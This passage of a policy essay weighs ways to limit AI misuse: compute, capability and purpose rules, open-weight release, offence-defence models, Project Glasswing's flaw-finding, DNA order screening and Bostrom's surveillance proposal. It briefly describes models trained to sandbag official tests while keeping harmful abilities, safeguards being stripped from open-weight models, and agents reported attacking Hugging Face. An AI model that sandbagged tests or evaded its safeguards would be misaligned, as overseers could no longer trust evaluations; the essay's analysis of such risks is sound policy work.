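| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day's email at a 1,000-person company | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for four hours | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Writing 65,000 posts for a disinformation campaign | about 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training a system that recommends products or adverts | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

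His conclusion does not hold for the call centre and the email screening, which need far less computing than the posts. But his policy argument depends only on some ordinary work needing more, as the protein research and the recommendation system do. A limit on computing low enough to prevent someone from writing 65,000 posts would also stop a biologist from running a routine experiment.

### Rules based on size

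Governments have nevertheless used compute thresholds, which are legal cutoffs based on the amount of computation used in training, to decide which models to regulate. Computation is easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much a model will need before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers of models classified this way have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing that risk.

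This threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so it does not cover narrow systems of any size. Most narrow systems would fall far below it anyway. AlphaFold, for example, would have needed 100,000 times as much computing to reach it.

A 2023 US executive order tried to cover biological models by setting a lower reporting threshold for them. Developers had to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³. Even that was a thousand times the computation used to train AlphaFold, so the rule would have covered only unusually large biological models. It also did not forbid anyone to build or publish a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

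Models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time, because developers need less computing to reach the same capability (the access effect). Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. It estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took only about 5.8 × 10²⁴, yet Kimi scores far higher on Epoch's capability index (148 compared with 126). Epoch's estimates for several other strong open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, are also below the threshold. The European Commission can still designate such models, but it has to judge them by something other than the amount of computing used to train them.

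The best argument for size rules is that they apply to the few companies most likely to reach a new danger first. Pilz and colleagues think oversight of these companies can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". Puri accepts that limits on computing could reduce harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of drones. But size rules and computing limits do little to stop someone who downloads a finished model, since that person may do no training and needs very little computing to use it.

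### Rules based on capability

A rule can instead depend on what a model can do. So far, most such rules are policies that AI companies have written for themselves. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has passed a certain level of ability in a dangerous field, the company must add particular safeguards, such as restricting the model to vetted users or not releasing it publicly. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos only to selected defenders.

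In August 2026, Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, took the milder step of delaying publication of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. It judged the model to be so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed the time to test and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. The delay could not give Z.ai control over the model after release.

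Capability rules could cover dangerous narrow systems that are too small to reach a compute threshold. A protein-design tool that showed dangerous abilities in a test would need safeguards even if a student had trained it on one computer. But someone has to run the test, and the large companies that write these policies mostly build general models, while the biological tools come from many small groups around the world.

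The policies also cover only some kinds of harm. Nearly all set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An image generator that can fake a nude picture of a classmate reaches none of these thresholds. A capability threshold would not work well for image generators anyway, because drawing realistic bodies has many legitimate uses and a developer can't remove the harmful use by limiting realism.

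Tests have limits too. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A test may miss an ability that a determined user later finds. Puri adds that a dishonest developer could train a system to do badly on official tests but keep its harmful abilities for real use. Someone who builds a model to do harm will probably not submit it for testing.

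Even when a developer tests a model honestly, the result doesn't settle whether to release it. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biology problems relevant to weapons. According to Zhang, it scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model could add new biological capabilities, but found that other open-weight models did about as well, and it published the weights. A regulator might have agreed if it considered only the risk the model added to what was already available, but might have refused if it considered the model's total danger.

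### Rules based on purpose

The EU has also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual fakes of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Similarly, UK offences cover AI tools made or adapted to produce abuse images of children.

Purpose rules suit nudify apps because they apply regardless of a model's size or general ability. DeepNude, an early app of this kind, ran on a lightweight model that no compute threshold would have covered. People downloaded it over 95,000 times in its first week in 2019, and others put up copies after the original page came down, as Puri recounts. A law can stop a company from openly advertising such an app, but it cannot delete the copies people already have.

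A ban on nudify apps is harder to apply to systems with many purposes. A seller might describe a nudify app as a photo editor. Grok's developer did not build it as a nudify app, so whether a ban covers it depends on whether the law applies only to tools intended for that use or also requires reasonable safeguards against foreseeable abuse. Requiring safeguards covers more harm, but it places a duty on every developer of an image editor, even though most users have done nothing wrong.

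Rules based on a model's intended purpose work badly for chemistry and biology. Researchers used a model built to find medicines to design toxic molecules, and a law based only on intended purpose would have allowed that model. Object-recognition models pose a similar problem, because software that finds vehicles for a traffic survey could also help an armed drone find them.

The table shows how these rules would apply to five kinds of system.

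| System | Size rule | Capability rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify app | Not covered | Not covered by current company policies | Covered |
| Biological design tool | Only the largest, under the revoked US order | Covered if someone has to test it | Not covered if made for research |
| Object-recognition model | Not covered | Not covered by current company policies | Covered only if the law names weapons and the maker intends one |
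| Small language model used for fraud | Not covered | Rarely covered | Not covered, since it has many lawful uses |
| Leading general-purpose model | Covered, except for some open-weight models | Covered if the tests are honest and thorough | Covered only if the law also requires safeguards |

A government could combine all three, but the hardest case would still be a small language model that a fraudster runs at home. It is too small to reach a threshold, its abilities are too ordinary to fail a capability test, and it has too many other uses to be banned for its purpose.

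### Whether developers should publish the weights

Most of these rules place duties on developers, who can carry out far fewer of them once a model's weights are public. As a result, the dispute about misuse often becomes one about open release.

AISI warns about the risks of open release but also lists several advantages. Users can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study it in ways that a hosted service does not allow, including for some safety work. Open release also leaves less power with a few companies. Open-weight models can help defenders as well. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its response, according to The Decoder.

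Supporters can also argue that publishing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had not shown how much risk open models added. This was a fair criticism of the evidence in early 2024, but it doesn't rule out future risk, because each new model may be able to do something older ones could not.

The main argument for restriction is that developers cannot recall a model or control its use after publishing its weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps a little, but CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those resist manipulation through ordinary prompts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the same point about GLM-5.2, which is only months behind the leading US models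 in ability but far behind in safeguards.

If a developer misjudges the risk of a hosted model, the mistake may last a few days, but the same mistake with an open-weight model lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. This difference is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before an open release, but a weaker reason to ban open releases altogether, because most models will never add much to what criminals can already do.

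The disagreement over hacking sharpened in October 2026, after a run of disclosures of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the cyber risks of AI models had started to materialise, but that the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working". The disclosures don't by themselves settle the argument about open models. Flaws can come to light because defenders report them or because attackers exploit them, and either group could have used closed models.

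Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Pilz and colleagues suggest giving the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. This would preserve much of the scientific benefit, but small businesses could not run the models themselves. A developer could also wait until defenders have had time to use the model. Z.ai's two-week delay was short for this purpose, since many organisations take longer than that to install a security fix, and the gap between closed and open models is already several months.

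How much developers can prevent by holding back models depends on the harm and on what other developers do. It is too late to prevent sexual fakes this way, because models good enough to make them are already on a great many private computers. In hacking and biology, newer models are still adding abilities, so delaying a release can delay misuse. But Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have all published capable models, and if one of them held back its next model, the delay would last only until another released an equivalent.

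## Whether benign AI systems protect against harmful ones

Delaying the release of a capable model helps only if defenders use the delay. Optimists expect them to, and argue that defenders who set their AI against harmful systems should win, because people with good intentions own most of the world's AI systems and have far more money and computing power than criminals.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun gave a short version of this argument in the 2016 post that Muehlhauser reprinted. If someone builds a malevolent general AI, he wrote, we can build a narrow AI whose only purpose is to destroy it. If both have the same computing power, he argued, the narrow AI wins because it can use all of its power to attack, while the general AI has to use some to take over the world and has less left to defend itself.

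LeCun tagged the post as not really serious, but he repeated the idea without that label in 2019, in a public Facebook debate with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* reprints many of the comments. LeCun wrote that a machine designed solely to neutralise an evil superintelligence would win every time if the two had similar computing power, "because specialized machines always beat general ones". He added that a virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.

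LeCun's argument that benign AI systems can stop harmful ones is better than his joking first version suggests. A defensive system only needs to be good enough at stopping its opponent, just as a chess program can beat people who are better than it at everything else. The benign majority could also have much more computing power than the harmful systems, while LeCun assumes only an equal share.

Muehlhauser assumed that the "not really serious" tag referred to this proposal, so he did not try to refute it and answered only LeCun's comments on the risks of general AI.

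Tony Zador, who took LeCun's side in the debate, suggested well-armed "protector robots" that would stop other robots from killing people. Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that a machine armed to destroy other machines could itself have the wrong goals. A similar worry about misuse is that someone could steal the defensive system and turn it on other targets.

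Bengio also doubted that one AI could reliably keep another in check. LeCun had compared this to training an image generator, where one model makes pictures and another judges them. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a judge that never changes doesn't work properly. Criminals can exploit the same weakness if they can test their fakes on a fixed detector until one passes.

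### The same premise helps a specialised attacker

If specialists beat generalists, a specialised attacker has an advantage too, and LeCun's own example, the virus, is a specialised attacker. A criminal with a narrow tool also has no plan to take over the world, which was the distraction that was supposed to weaken the attacker.

Suppose an attacker and a defender each have 100 units of computing power. If the attacker is a general AI that uses 80 units for world conquest, it has 20 left to protect itself from LeCun's specialized defender, which can use all 100 and so has a fivefold advantage. A criminal, however, can aim all 100 units at one hospital. If the defender has to protect 100 hospitals separately, each gets one unit, and the criminal has a hundredfold advantage at the hospital he chooses.

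If all the hospitals use the same program, the defender can spend 100 units on repairing it and send every hospital a copy of the repair, which makes the two sides equal again. Whether specialised defence works therefore depends heavily on how easily a defence can be copied from one target to the next.

LeCun's other reassurances also apply better to accidents than to misuse. He told Russell that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguards, and that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". A bad actor may deliberately leave out the safeguards and may well design such a threat.

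### When a benign majority helps

A translation app protects nobody from a cloned voice, however many people use it. A harmless AI system reduces the damage from a harmful one only if:

- someone has assigned it to defence
- it works in the same domain as the attack
- it acts in time
- it covers the targets that attackers choose.

A defence that covers 95% of a million computer systems still leaves 50,000 unprotected. How much this matters depends on whether the harm grows with each system breached or a single breach is enough to cause serious harm.

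Suppose there are a million systems, and fraudsters attack every unprotected one once a year, taking $1,000 each time. A defence that protects 95% of the systems cuts the yearly loss from $1 billion to $50 million. But if the fraudsters only have time for 10,000 attacks a year and can tell which systems are unprotected, the same defence doesn't reduce losses, because they still have 50,000 systems to choose from. Losses start to fall only when the defence covers more than 99% of systems.

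Suppose that a breach of any one system would cause a catastrophe, and that 1,000 attackers each try one system at random. The same defence reduces the expected number of successes from 1,000 to 50, but at least one success is still almost certain. To reduce the chance of a catastrophe to about 10%, the defence would have to cover 99.99% of the systems, leaving only 100 open.

### What happens when both sides invest more

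The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack in a given domain compared with how hard it is to defend. Some researchers express it as a fixed ratio. For example, if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance can change as both sides spend more, even if their relative spending stays the same. This matters for AI because AI lets both attackers and defenders do much more of the same work.

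One of their models concerns flaws in software. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number is

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
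|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | about 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | about 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because when both sides have found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few remain for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect investment to help offence first and defence later wherever a defender can eventually cover every point of attack and covering a point is enough to protect it. They see the same logic in the German invasion of France in 1940, which exploited a gap in France's fortifications. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been able to close the gap.

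Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time, ten missiles fired against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, while 1,000 against 1,000 produce 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms might eventually favour the defender, but they are far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

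The software model's assumptions may be wrong. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits. In the long run, defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

The model treats every flaw that the defender finds as repaired, which is often untrue. Suppose each side finds x flaws and the defender repairs a share q of its own. The attacker can then use

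x × (1 − qx/N)

If defenders repair one tenth of the flaws they find, and both sides find all 100, the attacker can use 90 of them. As long as defenders repair less than half of what they find, better search tools for both sides keep helping the attacker, and there is no later phase in which they favour defence.

### Six factors that affect the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe look at how much each side invests. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, ask which features of an AI system and its surroundings lead to more harmful or more protective uses. They treat society as a whole as the defender and list six factors:

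- **Capability** covers both the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them.
- **Access** is who can use the system, at what cost and with how much control.
- **Adaptability** is how easily people can modify the system or transfer its abilities to another model.
- **Release** is how the developer distributes the system and how easily it fits into other products.
- **Safeguards** include refusals, monitoring and audits.
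- **Context** includes regulation and international tension.

Most of the factors Corsi and colleagues list can help either attackers or defenders. In their disinformation example, people can adapt an open model to write convincing falsehoods or to detect them. Corsi and colleagues still think attackers often have an advantage, because exploiting one weakness usually takes less coordination than protecting everything. They don't measure or weight the factors, so readers can't tell from the list which side is ahead in a particular domain.

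Policy could make a difference by influencing who gets access to a model first. A more capable or adaptable model helps whoever has it, but a developer can give defenders access before others. Corsi and colleagues note that access is also unequal among defenders, because people without the necessary skills or a good internet connection can't use AI to protect themselves.

### Spam and pandemics

Spam filters meet all the conditions for a useful defence. A few large email providers filter messages for many people. When a provider improves its filter, all its customers benefit without installing anything, and each message they mark as spam gives the provider a new training example. A missed message usually wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, so a filter can let some spam through and still be a success, although a single well-aimed message can cost a company millions.

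Defence against a pandemic is much slower. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing caused most of the delay, and specialised AI speeds up design more than either. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks, so even a much faster response could arrive late. Each person also needs their own dose, whereas a software repair costs almost nothing to copy.

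Pandemic defence has one advantage over computer security in that it can work without reaching everybody. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, making two-thirds of the population immune is enough for the outbreak to shrink. Delay is then a bigger problem than incomplete coverage.

Software repair falls between the two, because a repair is easy to copy, but someone has to write it and every user has to install it.

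### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing tests whether defenders can use a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. It chose partners whose software many people depend on.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the project's partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

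Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic itself had found about 5,500 in open-source software by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times as large. That estimate is uncertain. Only 33 organisations supplied data, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), and those with the most to report may have been more likely to reply.

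Repair has been much slower, though the published figures vary widely. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 97 repairs among the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by late May. The lowest rate is in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck. The highest recent rate is Anthropic's own, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

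| Source and date in 2026 | Flaws counted | Repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, 22 May | 1,596 reported to open-source projects | 97 | 6% |
| Punto Informatico, October | about 134,500 found by partners and Anthropic | over 9,300 | 7% |
| VulnCheck, 9 November | 37,966 findings by Anthropic | 217 | 0.6% |
| EconoTimes, 30 November | 5,087 in open-source projects | 629 | 12% |

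VulnCheck's 0.6% understates the repair rate, since it includes findings that nobody had yet reported to the software's maintainers. But even the highest rate in the table is far below one half. Under the extended model, better search tools will help attackers more than defenders if these rates don't improve.

A shortage of people causes most of the delay. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code are faster. Anthropic reported that business customers had used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic has since fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

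Inaccurate reports take up maintainers' time too. In May Anthropic said 90.6% of the 1,752 findings experts had checked were real flaws, but a real flaw can be less serious than reported. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck later reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being security flaws. The reports came from a scanner whose findings no person had reviewed, so the rejections don't contradict the 90.6% figure, but curl's maintainers still had to read them.

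In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic has withheld the details others would need to check its claims, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about Mythos, defenders had less of a head start than Anthropic thought, because attackers could already have found the same flaws with other models.

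Defenders were always going to have only a short head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models in the same class as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has already completed the same 32-step test attack as Mythos, though only once.

Coverage is harder to judge. The June expansion brought the number of organisations to about 200, a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would probably need the most advanced tools. However, one partner's repair can protect all its users, and for most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A repair protects only those who install it, and publishing it can show attackers what the flaw was.

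Anthropic now sees more cases of different people finding the same flaw, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap favours defenders, but only because they repair the flaws they find. If they take months to repair a flaw, more overlap makes an attacker more likely to find it in the meantime.

In response, from January 2027 Anthropic will give developers 30 days instead of 90 to repair a serious flaw before making it public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, will move to 30 days in 2028. A shorter deadline pressures companies that have been slow to act, but it doesn't give volunteers more time. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said he fears they will "burn out and give up".

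Nobody has yet measured how many attacks Glasswing prevented. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, and knows of only two that attackers have used. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them.

### Whether a few harmful systems could outrun many good ones

In the 2019 debate, Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no one would release a dangerous AI through stupidity or greed, and said this was a serious concern even without superintelligence. The worry is that a few harmful systems could cause damage before a much larger number of benign ones responded. Corsi and colleagues similarly argue that attackers can expand their operations with fewer resources than an effective defence requires.

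Defenders also have to follow rules that attackers ignore, and building more benign AI systems doesn't remove the delays this causes. Defenders have to test a fix so that it doesn't break a hospital's computers, for example, and they need the owner's permission to install it. Using a benign AI to break into computers and fix them without permission would be the same offence that the attackers commit.

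LeCun replied that societies have long controlled dangerous people and organisations through law. He compared defensive AI to a police force with authority only over other AI systems, and expected AI to be easier to control than people because its developers can change its objectives directly. But developers can't change the objectives of a copy running on a criminal's own computer. Police also usually arrive after a crime, which is too late if the first successful attack is catastrophic.

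The case that benign AI can protect against harmful AI is stronger in software, where defenders can do much of their work before an attack begins. Anthropic hopes to give defenders a permanent advantage by removing flaws from existing programs and catching new ones before release. If this works, even much better models should find fewer serious flaws in each new version of a well-maintained program such as Firefox. But finding more flaws won't help users of rarely updated software until somebody installs the fixes.

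## Controls outside the model, and how to rank them

Criminals who run a model at home don't depend on its developer, but most still depend on other people or firms. The owner of a nudify app needs a company to process payments, a fraudster needs a bank to release the victim's money, and someone who wants to turn a biological design into a virus needs DNA. Each of these steps is a control point if only a few people or firms control it and can stop the harm there.

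A control is worth less if offenders can easily find another way to cause the same harm. If it blocks 100 offenders, but 60 of them then cause that harm by other means, it has prevented only 40 cases.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who screen orders look for sequences associated with pathogens or toxins. If they find one, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Chan and colleagues call this a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule.

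The check applies whichever AI model produced the design, so it also covers designs from small and open-weight models that no developer can supervise. AI can still weaken the check, since proteins redesigned with AI got past some screening software until its makers updated it.

The table shows the law in late 2026. The US entry is based on NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, and the other two are based on Mehta and Hopkins (2026), *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

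| | Status | Who has to comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences | Loss of funding, and up to five years without access to more |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |

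British ministers have also considered a screening law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

The US policy requires federally funded laboratories to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones may run only jobs that verified software has approved.

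The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The uncovered share of the risk could be much larger, because a bad actor can choose the route without checks. Some suppliers will probably screen all customers once they have the software, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it.

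*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes three specialists who broadly welcome the policy but see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks it will make misuse harder, but notes that an attacker could spread purchases over several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says that older benchtop machines remain in use and that scientists have other ways to modify DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

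### How well screening works

Screening has done poorly in tests so far. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory placed orders that should have raised suspicion. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the material. They included 12 of the 13 members of the industry's own screening consortium, so a promise to screen made little difference in this test.

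Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can confirm, according to the same paper. Some of the others may screen without saying so, and the 69 could handle far more than a tenth of all orders if they include the biggest companies.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

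Screening that stops 90% of dangerous orders would not be enough if attackers could keep trying. An attacker who approached ten suppliers, with independent chances at each, would have a 65% chance of getting an order shipped. If the first refusal led police to the attacker, the chance would be only 10%. The duty to report suspicious orders may therefore matter as much as the screening.

Wider screening also depends on who pays for it. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, says suppliers who skip screening may win the order, and he wants a law that binds everyone. He has a commercial interest in such a law, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can favour large companies over small ones. But Zakaria and colleagues cite studies for the UK and EU in which the benefits of screening exceeded the costs. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), from researchers, security experts and former White House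 officials, also calls for a legal duty to screen.

A US law requiring suppliers to screen synthetic DNA orders could also reduce risk from orders placed abroad. American buyers account for 30–40% of purchases, but Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for the whole US market might reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. A US Senate bill that would set such rules, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, describes screening as a short-term "stopgap" while the government builds broader oversight.

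### Payment firms, app stores and hosts

Someone who uses a commercial nudify app has to find it, open it and pay for it, and large companies often control those steps. The payment may be the easiest step to block. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced how spammers made money from medicines, counterfeit goods and software, and found that a handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the products. A payment rule would have had to change only those banks' behaviour, while a spam filter has to recognise an enormous number of messages.

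Payments for nudify apps may be less concentrated, but cutting off an operator's payment account still has an advantage over removing a single app. One operator can run several apps and can easily bring back a removed one under a new name and icon. Opening a new payment account usually requires an identity check.

The number of images Grok produced fell sharply after X limited requests to paying users, which is the best evidence that a service can reduce this abuse.

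The message board where people asked strangers for fakes also suggests that small obstacles matter. Most requests there went unanswered, and many of the requesters presumably could not make a fake themselves, so closing an easy-to-use service should stop some people altogether. It will do much less to stop the regular posters, who already have the software on their own computers.

Operators can respond by moving from app stores to websites, from card payments to cryptocurrency, or to a host in another country. They lose some customers with each move, but probably not the most determined ones.

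The main side effect is that private companies decide who can do business. A payment firm that wants to avoid trouble may also drop lawful adult sites or artists, who have no court to appeal to. A public rule that names the banned service and allows appeals would reduce this problem. The EU's ban on nudification tools gives European firms such a rule.

### Making targets harder to hurt

In a call-back check, an employee who receives an urgent request for money hangs up and calls the supposed sender on a number the company already has on file. The quality of the cloned voice then makes no difference, because the call goes to the real person's phone. To get past the check, the fraudster would have to take over that phone or change the number on file.

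This check would stop only a small part of AI-related fraud. Distress calls and false requests to businesses accounted for about 4% of the AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025, and most of the rest came from fake investments. A victim who believes in the investment will confirm the payment when the bank calls.

A delay on large payments to new recipients would probably help those victims more, since it gives relatives or bank staff time to intervene. It would also inconvenience honest customers who need to pay quickly, and fraudsters can try to get around it by coaching victims on what to tell the bank or asking for several smaller payments. Call-backs and delays also work against criminals who don't use AI, so the FBI's AI figures understate the value of these controls.

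Project Glasswing suggests that software defence needs people to fix flaws more than it needs another tool to find them. Paying maintainers and turning on automatic updates would speed up repairs. Attackers can still look for organisations that never install updates, such as a small clinic whose staff are afraid to restart an old computer.

Vaccines and protective equipment complement each other in a pandemic. If an outbreak would stop growing only once two-thirds of the population were immune, halving transmission with respirators and cleaner indoor air would lower that threshold to one-third. Equipment can therefore slow the spread while factories make a vaccine, provided that people have it at the start of the outbreak and wear it properly.

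An attacker can get around vaccines more easily than respirators by switching to a different pathogen. A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few related ones, while a good respirator filters the air whatever is in it. But a respirator would not help against a disease that spreads through food or water.

Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, because they help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Britain has announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines. The government announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* promises £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share is mainly credits and access to their own models. The lab is new and has no results yet.

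### Investigating and deterring offenders

Police can act even when every technical control has failed. Men sentenced for sexual images in Seoul, Kansas, Ohio and Georgia received terms ranging from 18 months to 40 years, and they cannot easily harm more victims while in prison. Prosecution is especially useful against prolific offenders, such as the most active posters on the message board.

The court cases don't show how many other people the sentences deterred. Offenders can use anonymous accounts or work from a country that won't extradite them, and others may replace those who go to prison. Companies can help by reporting people who try to generate abuse imagery, since each report may give the police a lead.

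Deterrence fails against what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, but investigators can still stop these people before they attack if preparation takes months and involves purchases that somebody notices. A biological weapon is likely to require such preparation, but a fake picture is not.

### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Bostrom considers the usual remedies and finds that none works for every possible Type-1 vulnerability. In his "easy nukes" example, secrecy fails, and so do controls on materials, because the ingredients are everywhere. He concludes that a general solution would require states to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

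Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If the AI detects something suspicious, a human officer looks at the video and can ask for an explanation or send the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone in the world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of global GDP.

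The success of preventive policing would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, whether anyone could see the preparations, and whether they look different from lawful activity. All states would also have to take part if a single pathogen release could kill billions. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with much stronger global governance.

He claims that the Panopticon's protection counts in its favour, in proportion to the probability that the world is vulnerable. He doesn't say that governments should build it now. He deliberately leaves aside most of the arguments against it, but warns readers not to infer that those arguments are weak.

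One of them concerns false alarms. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing mass murder, and a system detects 99% of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom imagines that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people per plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

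The same system would miss 80 plotters, which is far too many if one of them could kill billions. It would have to detect about 99.999% of plotters to bring the expected number of misses below 0.1. Making a detector more sensitive usually also produces more false alarms. Officers could clear many of the people wrongly flagged by watching the video, but each investigation would intrude on an innocent person.

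Bostrom himself raises objections about liberty and abuse of power. A despot could use total surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to suppress people who live differently. People who know that everything they say is on record may also become more cautious and conventional. Ćirković's worry that repression radicalises people applies here too.

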